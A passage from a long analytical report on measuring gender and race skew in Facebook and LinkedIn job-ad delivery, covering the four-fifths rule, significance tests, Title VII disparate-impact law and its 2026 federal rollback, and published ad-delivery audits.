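| 55–45 | 20,000 | 0.82 | 14.1 | No | Yes |
| 60–40 | 50 | 0.67 | 1.4 | Yes | No |
| 60–40 | 20,000 | 0.67 | 28.3 | Yes | Yes |

A significance test measures how sure an auditor can be that a skew exists, not how large it is. An ad shown 51% to men and 49% to women over 20,000 impressions has a statistically significant skew, even though moving 200 impressions from men to women would eliminate it. An ad split 55–45 over 300 impressions has a gap five times as wide, but it isn't significant, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 12.

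Any skew becomes statistically significant if the campaign is large enough. A 60–40 split reaches two standard deviations at 100 impressions, a 55–45 split at 400 and a 51–49 split at 10,000. A court that relied on significance alone would therefore find a disparity in nearly every big campaign, since no ad platform picks viewers at random. It could also miss a consistent pattern across small campaigns. The Guidelines partly address this second problem by letting investigators consider results over a longer period. Ten campaigns of 300 impressions, each split 55–45, are together 5.5 standard deviations from an even split.

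False alarms matter too, because platforms run so many ads. If a platform chose viewers by coin toss, about 46 of every 1,000 ads would still have audiences more than two standard deviations from an even split.

All these calculations assume that each impression is a separate draw, which is untrue when a platform shows the same ad to the same person repeatedly. If every viewer of the 51–49 ad saw it five times, the 20,000 impressions would represent only 4,000 people, 2,040 men and 1,960 women, and the gap would fall from 2.8 standard deviations to 1.3. Even two showings each would reduce it to 2.0. Counting people instead of impressions mostly solves this, but it doesn't account for the platform learning during the campaign. If a few men click in the first hour, the platform may predict more clicks from other men, and those chance early clicks then affect later auctions. Running the same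 ad several times would show how much results vary by chance better than the formula does.

The agencies explained practical significance only by example. Suppose that refusing to hire anyone with an arrest record would disqualify 10 percent of Hispanic people nationwide and 4 percent of non-Hispanic white people. The pass rates would be 90 and 96 percent, a ratio of 0.94, which is well above the four-fifths threshold. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is large and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

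To reach that result, the agencies switched from counting the people who passed to counting the people who failed, the kind of switch Scanlan objects to. The same switch would make almost any skew in ad delivery look trivial. A better gauge of practical significance is probably how many more women would have seen the ad if they had been shown it at the same rate as men. That number is 4,000 in the original warehouse campaign, and 400 for the 51–49 ad if nobody saw it twice. No federal agency has said how large the number must be to count as practically significant.

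### From a disparity to a legal claim

A worker who proves a disparity has not yet won. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes the three steps that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991:

1. The worker must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
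3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

A woman who never saw a warehouse job ad can't win a suit against the employer just by showing that most of its workers are men. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that staff were mostly white in some jobs and mostly nonwhite in others, but the Supreme Court rejected their claim because they had not tied the difference to a specific practice. Congress later overrode the part of the ruling that made workers disprove the employer's justification, but it kept the requirement to identify a cause.

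Maria might say that the practice was letting Meta's software choose who saw the ad. If the ad lost its auctions for women mainly because a cosmetics company outbid it, the employer would reply that the other company's bids caused the gap. Only Meta has the data needed to prove which explanation is right.

The employer would argue that paying for likely clicks brings in the most applicants for its money. That is a real business reason, though much weaker than evidence that people who click make better warehouse workers. Maria would then need to propose an alternative, such as a second campaign on a site that more women use, or delivery that the platform deliberately balances, as Meta agreed to do for housing ads in its settlement. The two sides would argue mainly about cost, because an alternative that brings in fewer applicants for the same money may not be equally effective. A 20-point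 gap could therefore be lawful if no alternative worked as well, and a much smaller gap could be unlawful if the employer had no good reason for it.

### The ratio as a software metric

Computer scientists have often stopped at the first step. Watkins and colleagues describe how researchers turned the four-fifths rule into a "disparate impact" metric, under which decisions have disparate impact if the minority group's rate of good outcomes is 80% of the majority's or less. Popular fairness toolkits include the metric, so a developer can easily mistake its output for a legal finding.

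The metric also copies the rule inaccurately. It omits the exceptions and the agencies' discretion, and it flags a ratio of exactly 0.8, which the agencies do not. It compares the minority with the majority, while the agencies compare each group with the one that has the highest rate. Suppose women are a fifth of an ad's eligible audience and see it at 1.5 times the men's rate. The agencies would divide the men's rate by the women's, get 0.67 and flag the result, but the metric would give 1.5 and not flag it.

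Watkins and colleagues are right that no calculation on a dataset can establish disparate impact in law, because a legal finding also depends on the choice of comparison population, the cause, the justification and the alternatives. But the four-fifths ratio can still be useful as a crude screen. The agencies preferred it to significance tests in 1979 because it is easy to calculate and because a large, real difference often fails a significance test when an employer hires only a few people. Ad platforms record so many impressions that almost any difference is statistically significant, which is another reason to prefer the ratio. An auditor could reasonably use the ratio to choose which ads to examine and a significance test to discard those with too few impressions to judge. Whether the ratio falls just above or just below 0.8 doesn't settle whether an ad's delivery was unlawful.

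### Whether showing an ad counts as selection

The Guidelines probably do not apply to ad delivery. They cover procedures for making employment decisions, and under section 2C recruitment practices are not selection procedures. The agencies describe an applicant as someone who has indicated an interest in being considered for a job, which a person cannot do before learning of the job. They also say that a college placement office is subject to the Guidelines if it refers some students to an employer and rejects others, but not if it refers every interested student, even if it also tells students about openings.

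An ad platform only tells people about jobs, but it chooses which people to tell. When an employer considers its own staff for promotion without inviting applications, federal agencies treat the way it identifies candidates as a selection procedure. An ad auction that decides who hears of a vacancy has much the same effect on the people it leaves out. Even so, the four-fifths rule applies to ads only by analogy, with the eligible audience in place of the applicants.

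Title VII is broader than the Guidelines. In guidance on hiring algorithms that it has since removed from its website, the EEOC wrote that the statute applies to all of an employer's practices, including recruitment. Maria could therefore sue over an ad even if no agency would apply the four-fifths rule to it.

One ad is also only part of an employer's recruiting. Under the Guidelines' "bottom line" approach, the agencies usually leave the separate parts of a hiring process alone if the whole process has no adverse impact. For example, a warehouse might find most of its men through Facebook and most of its women through a job center, and still hire in even proportions. That would probably satisfy investigators, but it is not a defense in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory step in the process.

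It is also unclear which company Maria should sue. Title VII covers employers, employment agencies, unions and training programs. An employer cannot avoid the Guidelines by having an employment agency run its selection procedure, and by the same reasoning it might be liable for a platform's choices. But only Meta controls the auctions. Meta isn't the employer, would deny being an employment agency, and has a further defense under Section 230.

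In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the company's ad tools at that stage of the case, and let a woman proceed with a suit over insurance ads that she said Facebook kept from women and older people. She relied on a state civil-rights law that requires proof of intent, so the ruling gives little support to claims based on effects alone. The lawsuit over college ads also raises the question of a platform's own responsibility. With job ads, there is a risk that neither the employer nor the platform is liable, because the employer did not cause the skew and the platform did not offer the job.

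### What remains in December 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in an opinion addressed to the EEOC that the commission's interpretation of Title VII, including the Guidelines, is unconstitutional. This went further than Executive Order 14281, which President Trump had signed in April 2025. The office's main argument is that an employer that fears liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid them, as New Haven did when it threw out a firefighters' promotion exam on which white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

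The office wants courts to use disparate impact only to detect probable intent. It would presume that job requirements and selection procedures are job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary, require workers to rule out outside causes, and reject any alternative that costs the employer more. Maria would almost certainly lose under those standards, because a rival's higher bid is an outside cause and few people would call paying for clicks irrational.

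*Griggs* is the strongest objection to this reading, because the Supreme Court imposed liability there even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power. Its worry about incentives applies more strongly to ads, since a platform that corrects a skew by sex or race has to estimate the sex or race of its users. The opinion criticizes the demand that employers who fall below the four-fifths threshold produce detailed studies showing that a test predicts job performance, but it doesn't discuss the threshold itself.

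Other agencies have acted on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed the Guidelines from the federal government's hiring rules. In July the EEOC listed their repeal among ten planned actions, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360 reports in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the commission has since sent the proposal to the White House for review. As of early December 2026 the Guidelines still appear to be formally in force, but probably not for long. The commission has already withdrawn its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal histories, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The agencies had themselves used arrest records as an example of a gap that mattered despite a ratio of 0.94.

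On December 8 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race and sex of their workers each year. Such figures seldom prove discrimination, but investigators often look at them first, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, argued that companies had misused the data to favor some groups and that investigators can still subpoena it. Kalpana Kotagal, its only Democrat, replied that discrimination would be harder to prove. The four-fifths rule was meant to help investigators decide where to look, so it has little effect without the figures or an agency willing to examine them.

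Elsewhere in the federal government the retreat is just as broad:

- **Housing:** HUD's proposed repeal would leave claimants relying on *Inclusive Communities*, and in that decision the Supreme Court warned against basing liability on a statistical disparity alone.
- **Credit:** A month after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule took effect, the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact discrimination cases, as Law360 reported in *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
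- **Education:** In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. The Education Department did the same for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

Withdrawing the Guidelines removes a screening tool but leaves the legal standard under Title VII unchanged, because the EEOC has never had the power to write binding rules about what counts as discrimination under that law. Its binding rules can cover only procedure, record-keeping and reporting, according to its regulatory plan (EEOC, 2026). Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII and state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026), though judges may find the Justice Department's arguments persuasive.

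Some states have moved the other way, with rules that fit ad delivery better than the federal ones. California's regulations on automated decisions in employment, in effect since October 2025, explicitly cover directing job ads to targeted groups. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment or hiring. New Jersey adopted disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that also cover housing and lending. California's employment regulations have long incorporated the 1978 Guidelines by reference, so the four-fifths rule may survive there after the federal government repeals it.

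## Lumber, cashier and STEM job ads: the first measured skews

The four-fifths rule and the significance tests were built for hiring, where an employer knows who applied and whom it turned down. With ads, someone first had to show that delivery skews even when the advertiser has not asked for it. When HUD sued Facebook over housing ads in March 2019, the company replied that the agency had "no evidence" that its delivery system played a role in discrimination. Days later, Ali and colleagues published their experiments, for which they had bought a little over $8,500 of Facebook ads. Their results are still the clearest evidence on what causes skew, but Meta has since changed how it delivers job and housing ads.

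### Running ads side by side

An audience of 60 percent men proves little on its own, because more men may have been online that day or women may have cost more to reach. The researchers therefore ran two or more ads at the same time, with the same targeting and budget, and compared their audiences. Anything that affects all the ads equally cancels out, so the remaining difference comes from the one feature they varied, such as the picture.

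Facebook reported viewers' sex but not their race, so the researchers used location as a stand-in for race. North Carolina publishes its voter records, which give each voter's race. The researchers uploaded a list of 400,000 white voters from around Raleigh and Wilmington and 400,000 Black voters from around Charlotte, Greensboro and Greenville. They then counted a viewer in Raleigh as white and a viewer in Charlotte as Black. They also used a second list with the regions swapped, to check whether a difference between places was being mistaken for a difference between races. About 10 percent of viewers were outside both regions, so the researchers could not assign them a race.

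### Budgets and pictures

In the first experiment, Ali and colleagues ran the same ad at daily budgets from $1 to $50 and changed nothing else. The audience was more than 55 percent men at the lowest budgets and less than 45 percent men at the highest, as one would expect if it costs more to show ads to women.

The ad's content had a much bigger effect. The audience for a bodybuilding ad averaged more than 75 percent men, and the audience for a cosmetics ad more than 90 percent women. When the researchers reduced both ads to a blank image and a link, the audience was 48 percent men for bodybuilding and 40 percent men for cosmetics. Putting back the headline and text changed little, but putting back the picture restored the skew. When they swapped the two pictures six hours into a run, the gender makeup of the two audiences almost completely reversed, although men's and women's click rates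 had barely changed.

That suggested that Facebook's software was judging the pictures itself instead of waiting to see who clicked. To test this, the researchers took ten photographs, five stereotypically masculine and five stereotypically feminine, and made them about 98 percent transparent. A person looking at the ad saw a white square, but the image file still held the picture. With all US users eligible, the ads with invisible masculine pictures reached about 60 percent men and those with invisible feminine pictures about 45 percent, roughly the same as the visible versions. No viewer could have been reacting to a picture that nobody could see, so the software must have read the images and steered the ads accordingly. (In smaller audiences of randomly chosen users the gap was only 43 percent against 39, though still statistically significant.)

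### Jobs and homes

Skewed delivery matters more for job ads than for cosmetics ads, so the researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five stock photographs: a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, and a scene with no people. The ads ran for 24 hours to the same audience with the same bidding, and linked to real job listings.

| Job advertised | Audience reached |
|---|---|
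| Lumber industry | 90 percent men, 72 percent white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85 percent women |
| Taxi driver | 75 percent Black |
| Janitor | More than 65 percent women, more than 75 percent Black |

Nobody knows exactly how many of the eligible people were men, but comparing the two sets of ads removes the need to know. The lumber ads reached nine men for every woman and the cashier ads about 0.18. Both drew on the same eligible audience, so its make-up cancels when one figure is divided by the other. Men's likelihood of seeing the ads, relative to women's, was therefore about 51 times as high for the lumber ads as for the cashier ads.

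Price can't explain the 75-point gender gap between the lumber and cashier audiences. The ads ran at the same time against the same competitors. An ad that drew little interest might win only cheap auctions and so reach more men, but the budget experiment suggests this would shift the audience by only about ten points. The racial figures are a little less certain because the researchers sent the job ads to only one arrangement of regions. Some of the racial gap between the lumber and taxi ads could therefore reflect the jobs people in Raleigh and Charlotte are looking for.

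They ran the housing ads to both arrangements, which removes that doubt. The ads offered homes to rent or buy, some luxurious and some in need of repair, and ran alongside a generic ad that linked to Google. Some of the housing ads reached an audience that was 72 percent Black, and others only 51 percent. The uploaded lists were half Black and half white, so measured against them, the ads at 51 percent were almost perfectly balanced. But the generic ad also reached an audience that was roughly 72 percent Black. Measured against that ad, the housing ads at 72 percent had almost no skew, and Black users were only about 0.4 times as likely as white users to see those at 51 percent.

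The generic ad is probably the better guide because it reflects differences in how many voters of each race use Facebook and how often. It is still imperfect, since Facebook optimized its delivery too, so Ali and colleagues claim skew only where two ads run together reach different audiences. They do not claim that every skew is wrong, or that other lumber ads would be skewed in the same way.

### A STEM ad in 191 countries

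*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) reports a 2016 test that ran one Facebook ad in 191 countries for a website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The ad read "Information about STEM careers" and was targeted at all adults. The maximum bid started at 20 cents a click and was raised, to no more than 60 cents, in 29 countries where too few people had seen the ad. Each country's campaign was paused once more than 5,000 people had seen the ad.

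According to the paper's summary, more than 20 percent more men than women saw the ad. The paper's table adds up to about 2.53 million showings to men and 1.98 million to women, or 28 percent more to men. The gap was widest, in relative terms, at ages 35 to 44, where men got 45 percent more showings. Women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men did, so counting showings understates the gap in people reached. The regression results imply that women were about 44 percent of the showings but only about 41 percent of the people reached.

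Lambrecht and Tucker then tested whether the ad reached fewer women because women were less likely to click. Women clicked on 0.167 percent of showings and men on 0.131 percent. But the women who saw the ad may have been keener than women in general, because if it costs more to win an auction for a woman, the ad will win mainly where the platform expects a click. Still, when Lambrecht and Tucker asked 152 Americans how likely they would be to click, the men and women gave nearly the same answers.

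The gap did not clearly follow local attitudes either. It was about as wide in countries that scored well on the World Bank's measures of women's equality as elsewhere. That test is rough, because the researchers had scores for only 42 to 90 countries, depending on the measure, and counted the rest as low. When they counted showings of the ad instead of people who saw it, the gap was significantly wider where more women worked and narrower where more girls went to secondary school. Prejudice does not easily explain both results.

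The remaining explanation was price. Facebook recommended that advertisers bid about 5 cents more on average for women than for men, against a typical bid of 45 cents, and around 10 cents more for women between 25 and 44. Records from an online retailer suggest why. Women who clicked on its ads were likelier than men to put something in their shopping carts, so shops had good reason to outbid a careers website for them. The website itself paid almost exactly the same for men's and women's clicks, about 12 cents, but it had set one maximum bid for everybody, so those figures leave out the more expensive auctions it lost. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* mistook them for the difference in price between men and women, and reported that it was a tiny fraction of a cent.

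The ad also ran in the United States on other services, and men got more showings than women on all of them. On Google's display network women clicked far more often than men but got only 36 percent of showings, with 13 percent going to users of unknown sex, which fits the price explanation well. On Instagram women got 1,560 of about 11,200 showings. Their clicks cost nearly twice as much as men's, but men were also more than twice as likely to click, so predicted interest may have widened the gap. The Twitter result fits the price explanation least well, because the ad cost about 59 cents per thousand showings to women and 71 cents to men. But Twitter charged only when somebody engaged with the ad, so the lower figure may just mean that fewer women did.

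Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on price suggestive, which seems right. The evidence from Ali and colleagues' later experiment is stronger, because they changed only the ad budget and the share of women in the audience changed with it.

### A 90–10 split and a modest gap

The lumber ads and the STEM ad are useful for comparing percentage-point gaps with relative likelihood. The table assumes that women made up half of the eligible people in both cases.

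| Measure | Lumber ads, people reached | STEM ad, showings | STEM ad, people reached (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's and women's shares | 90–10 | 56–44 | 59–41 |
| Gap between audience shares | 80 points | 12 points | 18 points |
| Women's shortfall from the baseline | 40 points | 6 points | 9 points |
| Women's likelihood of seeing the ad, relative to men's | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The lumber skew is large by any sensible measure, but the STEM skew is harder to judge. Though the shortfall is only 6 points, the relative likelihood of 0.78 is just under the four-fifths threshold, and counting people instead of showings puts it well under.

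Judged by campaign size, however, the STEM ad matters more. The five lumber ads were a one-day experiment with a small budget, while the STEM ad reached about 1.45 million people. If it had reached women at the same rate as men, roughly 260,000 more women would have seen it. That is still a tiny fraction of the women on Facebook, so men's and women's exposure rates differed by far less than one percentage point.

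The STEM figures are also sensitive to the baseline. The paper reports that women held 44 percent of Facebook profiles worldwide but made up 59 percent of active users. Measured against the first figure, the showings have no skew. Measured against the second, women were 0.54 times as likely as men to see the ads. Neither baseline is quite right, because the website capped each country at about the same number of viewers, so Luxembourg counted for nearly as much as India. An eligible audience weighted by country would be better, but the paper doesn't give one. The lumber result doesn't depend on the baseline in this way. Even if women had made up only 20 percent of the eligible audience, they would still have been less than half as likely as men to see those ads.

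### Whether a skew caused by price is less wrong

If price alone produced the STEM skew, fewer women saw the ad because shops paid more to reach them. In that case, the skew didn't come from anyone at Facebook or the website thinking women unsuited to engineering, or from software predicting this from the ad's picture or wording. With the lumber ads, software apparently used a photograph and some text to predict who would respond, and its predictions matched old stereotypes about who does the work. Someone who objects to being stereotyped therefore has a complaint about the lumber ads that she doesn't have about the STEM ad.

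But if the harm to a woman is never hearing about an opportunity, the reason she didn't hear about it doesn't reduce that harm. The price difference also has some connection to gender stereotypes, since it rests partly on women doing most of the household shopping.

A skew caused by price reduces the number of women who see any ad with a low bid, so the shortfalls add up across a city's low-budget job ads. Tucker told Scientific American that the same economics would apply to ads for housing, insurance and jobs in banking. A skew caused by content is bad for a different reason, because it sorts people by sex, sending women away from lumber jobs and towards cashier jobs.

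Competition will not remove the problem either. The economist Gary Becker argued that firms willing to hire a shunned group have an advantage, because they can employ its members more cheaply. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that ad auctions reverse this, because women cost more to reach. An employer who insists on reaching them equally pays extra.

An employer willing to pay to reach men and women equally may have no way to do so. When the researchers tried to run the STEM ad as separate campaigns for men and women, so that they could buy equal numbers of views from each, Facebook rejected it because its anti-discrimination rules forbade job ads aimed at one sex. They add that publishing the algorithm would not have helped much, because an inspector would have found only software designed to keep advertisers' costs down.

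When price causes the skew, the employer is probably less to blame, and women are spared the insult of being judged unfit for the job. But those who miss the ad are hardly better off. The platform is harder to excuse, because it chose to make job ads outbid shoe ads and it collects the higher price. It could also offer advertisers balanced delivery, as Lambrecht and Tucker suggest. The dispute is then about who should pay the extra price of reaching women, rather than about prejudice.

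### Truck-driver ads and the missing baseline

Ali, Lambrecht and their co-authors designed their own ads, but outsiders looking at a real employer's ad usually have only the audience shares in Facebook's public ad library. In November 2019 Dolese Bros., a construction supplier in Oklahoma, ran a video ad for truck drivers through the portal Facebook had just built for job, housing and credit ads. The portal did not allow targeting by sex or age, and Dolese said it would gladly hire women. In December, ProPublica reported that more than 20,000 people had seen the ad in ten days and that 87 percent of them were men.

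With 20,000 viewers, chance is not a plausible explanation for an audience so far from even. But the figure doesn't show that Facebook caused the gap. The company had targeted people with interests that it thought would appeal to truck drivers, and the library does not record an advertiser's targeting. Depending on how many of those people were women, the same 87 percent could mean very different things:

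| Women's share of the eligible audience (assumed) | Women's likelihood of seeing the ad, relative to men's |
|---|---|
| 54 percent | 0.13 |
| 30 percent | 0.35 |
| 13 percent | 1.00 |
| 8 percent | 1.72 |

The ad would pass the four-fifths test if women were less than about 16 percent of the people Dolese targeted. Responsibility would then shift from Facebook's delivery to Dolese's choice of interests, though that would not make the targeting fair. The man in the video may also have contributed to the skew, given what Ali and colleagues found about pictures.

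The share of men and women who see an ad is easier to interpret when we know who applies. The Muslim Public Affairs Council's ad for a congressional internship reached 73 percent men, though its staff told ProPublica that far more women than men apply. Relative to that applicant pool, women were less than 0.37 times as likely as men to see the ad. An extreme share can be informative even without a baseline. A California plumbing company's job ad went only to men, which ProPublica thought should be impossible without targeting by sex. Its reporters had bought job ads aimed only at men under 40 by not labelling them as job ads, so the plumbing company's ad may have bypassed the portal in the same way.

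Researchers at Northeastern University and the nonprofit Upturn compared two audiences built with Facebook's "special ad audience" tool, which found users similar to those on an uploaded list without looking at their sex or age. One list held more than 11,000 Facebook employees and the other held as many random Americans. The same generic job ad reached an audience that was 88 percent men using the first list and 54 percent men using the second. Similarity tools can therefore cause skew, as pictures and prices can, because an employer whose staff are mostly men can reproduce that pattern without mentioning sex.

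In December 2022 Real Women in Trucking, a women drivers' group, tried to supply a baseline for real ads in a charge against Meta filed with the EEOC. Such a charge is a formal complaint that must come before a federal lawsuit under Title VII. It lists about 80 ads from Meta's archive, according to Insurance Journal's *Facebook Accused by Female Truckers of Skewing Job Ads* (2022). *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination* (2022), from the group's lawyers at Gupta Wessler, compares the ads' audiences with Facebook users interested in job hunting, of whom 54 percent were women and 28 percent were 55 or older. One truck-driver ad's audience was 6 percent women and 11 percent older people. By that baseline, women were about one-eighteenth as likely as men to see it, and older people about a third as likely as younger ones.

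Everyone who wants a job is a better baseline than none, but it is too broad, because many of those people don't want to drive a truck and an employer may have targeted a narrower group. The lawyers answer that some of the employers had asked for all sexes and ages and still reached audiences that were more than 99 percent men. That is much stronger evidence than the shares alone, provided those employers had set no other targeting that could explain the result. The 80 ads were also chosen for their lopsidedness, while employers publish more than 30,000 job ads on Facebook each day by the lawyers' own count. The sample can therefore be used to show that extreme skews happened, but not how often.

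In all twelve examples that the lawyers published, people aged 55 and over made up at most 13 percent of the audience. Job preferences could explain why men dominated the audiences for the mechanic and roofing ads and women dominated those for the administrative-assistant and homecare ads, but it is hard to believe that older people avoid all the occupations advertised. Some employers may have excluded them, though, since the charge also cites ads from September 2022 that only people under 55 could receive.

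The group claims that Meta's algorithm relies on each user's age and sex, AARP (2023) said when its lawyers joined the pending case. That claim matters more now than in 2022 because the EEOC planned in September 2025 to close nearly all charges based solely on unintentional discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). A charge that alleges direct use of sex and age might survive, while one based only on the audience shares would not. The commission does not make charges public, so outsiders can't easily tell what became of this one.

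Facebook has since changed how it delivers these ads. Under its 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta stopped offering the special ad audience tool for housing ads and built a system to correct skew by sex and race, which it voluntarily extended to job and credit ads. A lumber ad labelled as a job ad would probably not reach an audience that is 90 percent men today. But Ebadolahi (2025) explains in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the system covers only ads that the advertiser identifies as housing, job or credit ads, and Corpus and Koenecke note that it works only on Meta's own platforms.

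## Driver jobs and college ads: comparing two ads for the same opportunity

Meta could reply to the lumber experiment that if 90 percent of the people qualified for lumber work are men, a sensible employer would want an audience that is 90 percent men. Ali and colleagues can't rule out that the skew reflects qualifications, because they compared ads for lumber workers and cashiers, two jobs that call for different experience.

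Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this defence by advertising pairs of jobs that have much the same requirements but that different people tend to hold. Domino's and Instacart, a grocery-delivery service, both need delivery drivers. By the figures the researchers used, 98 percent of Domino's drivers are men, while more than half of Instacart's are women. Anyone qualified for one job is qualified for the other, so if women see the Instacart ad more often than the Domino's ad, qualifications can't be the reason.

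Imana and colleagues call the defence "bona fide occupational qualification". In Title VII, that phrase covers a narrow exception for jobs that only one sex can do, which hardly applies to pizza delivery. A platform would more plausibly argue that its ad delivery is job-related, which is the second step in a disparate-impact case, and the comparison is relevant to that argument too.

### Three pairs of employers

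As in the lumber experiment, we don't need to know the baseline if we compare two ads. The baseline here is the people in the targeted audience who are qualified for the job and online while the ads run. If delivery doesn't depend on sex or anything correlated with it, women's share of the first ad's audience, s₁, should equal their share of the second ad's audience, s₂.

Besides the driver jobs, the researchers advertised software-engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix and sales jobs at the car dealer Leith Automotive and Reeds Jewelers. Women hold about 14 percent of technical jobs at Nvidia, by an outside estimate, and 35 percent at Netflix. They make up 17.9 percent of sales staff in American car dealerships and 62 percent in jewelry stores.

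Some of these figures are rough. The Domino's figure comes from a 2018 pay report on British stores, although the ads were for jobs in North Carolina, and the sales figures describe whole industries, not the two companies. This matters little, because the figures only predict the direction of a skew. A difference between the two audiences would need explaining regardless of who works at the two companies.

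Each ad linked to a real vacancy and used neutral wording with a picture of the company's logo or office. The researchers spent $50 per ad in February 2021 and ran every pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, targeting a different set of North Carolina voters each time. LinkedIn doesn't tell advertisers the sex of the people who see an ad, so the researchers inferred it from location, much as Ali and colleagues had done for race. They took men's names from half of the state's counties and women's names from the other half.

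### Facebook and LinkedIn

To decide whether two audiences differed by more than chance, Imana and colleagues used a standard test for comparing proportions:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the two ads' impression counts, s is women's share of both audiences combined, and Z is the gap in standard deviations. The researchers counted any Z beyond 1.96 as significant.

On Facebook, all nine runs produced a significant gap in the same direction as the gender difference between the employers' workforces. Ads for Domino's, Nvidia and the car dealer reached relatively more men, and ads for Instacart, Netflix and the jeweler reached relatively more women. For the sales jobs, the Z-statistic was at least 11 in every run.

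A Z of 11 could reflect gaps of quite different sizes. If each ad had 3,000 impressions and a roughly even audience, women's share would differ by about 14 percentage points between the two ads. Relative to men, women would be about 1.8 times as likely to see the jeweler's ad as the car dealer's. With 10,000 impressions each, the same Z would mean a gap of 8 points and a ratio of about 1.4. If each person saw an ad four times, Z would fall by half, to 5.5, which is still far beyond chance.

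On LinkedIn the researchers found almost nothing. They published full counts for one of the three audiences, from which one can calculate both kinds of measure:

| Pair | Women's share of each audience | Gap | Ratio of women's relative likelihoods | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's, Instacart | 49.2 and 54.5 percent | 5.3 points | 1.24 | 1.59 |
| Nvidia, Netflix | 52.7 and 53.1 percent | 0.5 points | 1.02 | 0.15 |
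| Leith, Reeds | 52.5 and 46.4 percent | −6.1 points | 0.78 | −1.56 |

The ratio column shows women's likelihood of seeing the second ad relative to men's, divided by the same figure for the first ad. Only one of the nine LinkedIn runs was statistically significant, with a Z of 2.15, and its skew ran opposite to the gender difference between the employers' workforces. Nine tests of a perfectly neutral platform would produce at least one such false positive 37 percent of the time.

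These results are weaker evidence in LinkedIn's favor than they look. LinkedIn hides a county when two or fewer people there saw the ad, so the researchers couldn't assign a sex to between 31 and 44 percent of the impressions in the table. With only 300 to 500 usable impressions per ad, the test could detect only gaps of at least 6 to 8 points. The Domino's–Instacart gap of 5.3 points might be noise or a real skew that a larger campaign would have confirmed. The direction of the gaps does favor LinkedIn, though, since a platform that copied workforce patterns would be unlikely to show the car dealer's ad to more women than the jeweler's.

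The researchers first ran the ads with a "conversion" objective, which tells the platform to look for people likely to act on an ad, for example by applying. Employers might share the blame for any skew that results. The researchers then repeated the Facebook ads with the "reach" objective, which asks the platform to show the ad to as many people as possible. The gaps narrowed, but seven of the nine runs still had a significant skew. Imana and colleagues hold Facebook responsible for the remaining skew, because an employer who chooses "reach" has not asked for people likely to click.

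### Any significant gap

Imana and colleagues would call a platform's algorithm discriminatory if it showed the Instacart ad to relatively more women than the Domino's ad. They therefore treat any statistically significant difference that qualifications can't explain as discriminatory, however small.

Because this test relies on statistical significance alone, its result depends on the auditor's budget. With evenly split audiences, the smallest significant gap is about 3 percentage points at 2,000 impressions per ad and 0.14 points at a million impressions per ad. A platform could therefore pass a $50 audit and fail a $5,000 one with no change in how it delivers ads.

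One fix is to require a minimum difference as well. A regulator could borrow the 0.8 threshold from the four-fifths rule and act only when one group's relative likelihood of seeing one ad is less than 0.8 times its relative likelihood of seeing the other. For audiences near an even split, that is a gap of about 5.6 percentage points. There's no particular reason 0.8 should be the right threshold here, but some minimum would keep sample size from deciding the case.

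Another difficulty is that equally qualified people may not be equally interested in a job. Women may, on average, prefer shopping for groceries to delivering pizzas at night, and men may prefer selling cars to selling necklaces. If so, Facebook might have correctly predicted who would apply. Imana and colleagues regard likely engagement as a business aim, not a qualification, and think the law may not accept it as an excuse. A platform would answer that interest matters to employers too, because uninterested people don't apply.

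The paired ads alone can't settle whether the interest defence is right. The rates at which men and women apply after seeing each ad would be better evidence. If women who saw the Domino's ad applied as often as men did, the defence would look weak, but it could still be right, because the platform chose those women for their predicted interest. The defence is also partly circular, since the software learns from past behavior and people can't click on jobs they never saw. The experiments do show that sex, or something correlated with it, affected delivery among equally qualified people, but not whether the prediction was false.

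A paired audit is good at proving discrimination, but a platform can pass one and still discriminate. The audit detects differences in how the platform treats two employers, so it can miss a bias against women in the whole occupation. If Facebook showed both driver ads to audiences that were 85 percent men, the gap between them would be zero and the platform would pass, even if half of the qualified people were women.

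A woman who sees Instacart's ad instead of Domino's still learns of a driving job with similar requirements, so her loss from this single pair seems small. The loss is larger if one job pays better, and it adds up if the same sorting happens across many employers. Two paired college ads, by contrast, can differ a great deal in value to the person who answers.

### For-profit and public colleges

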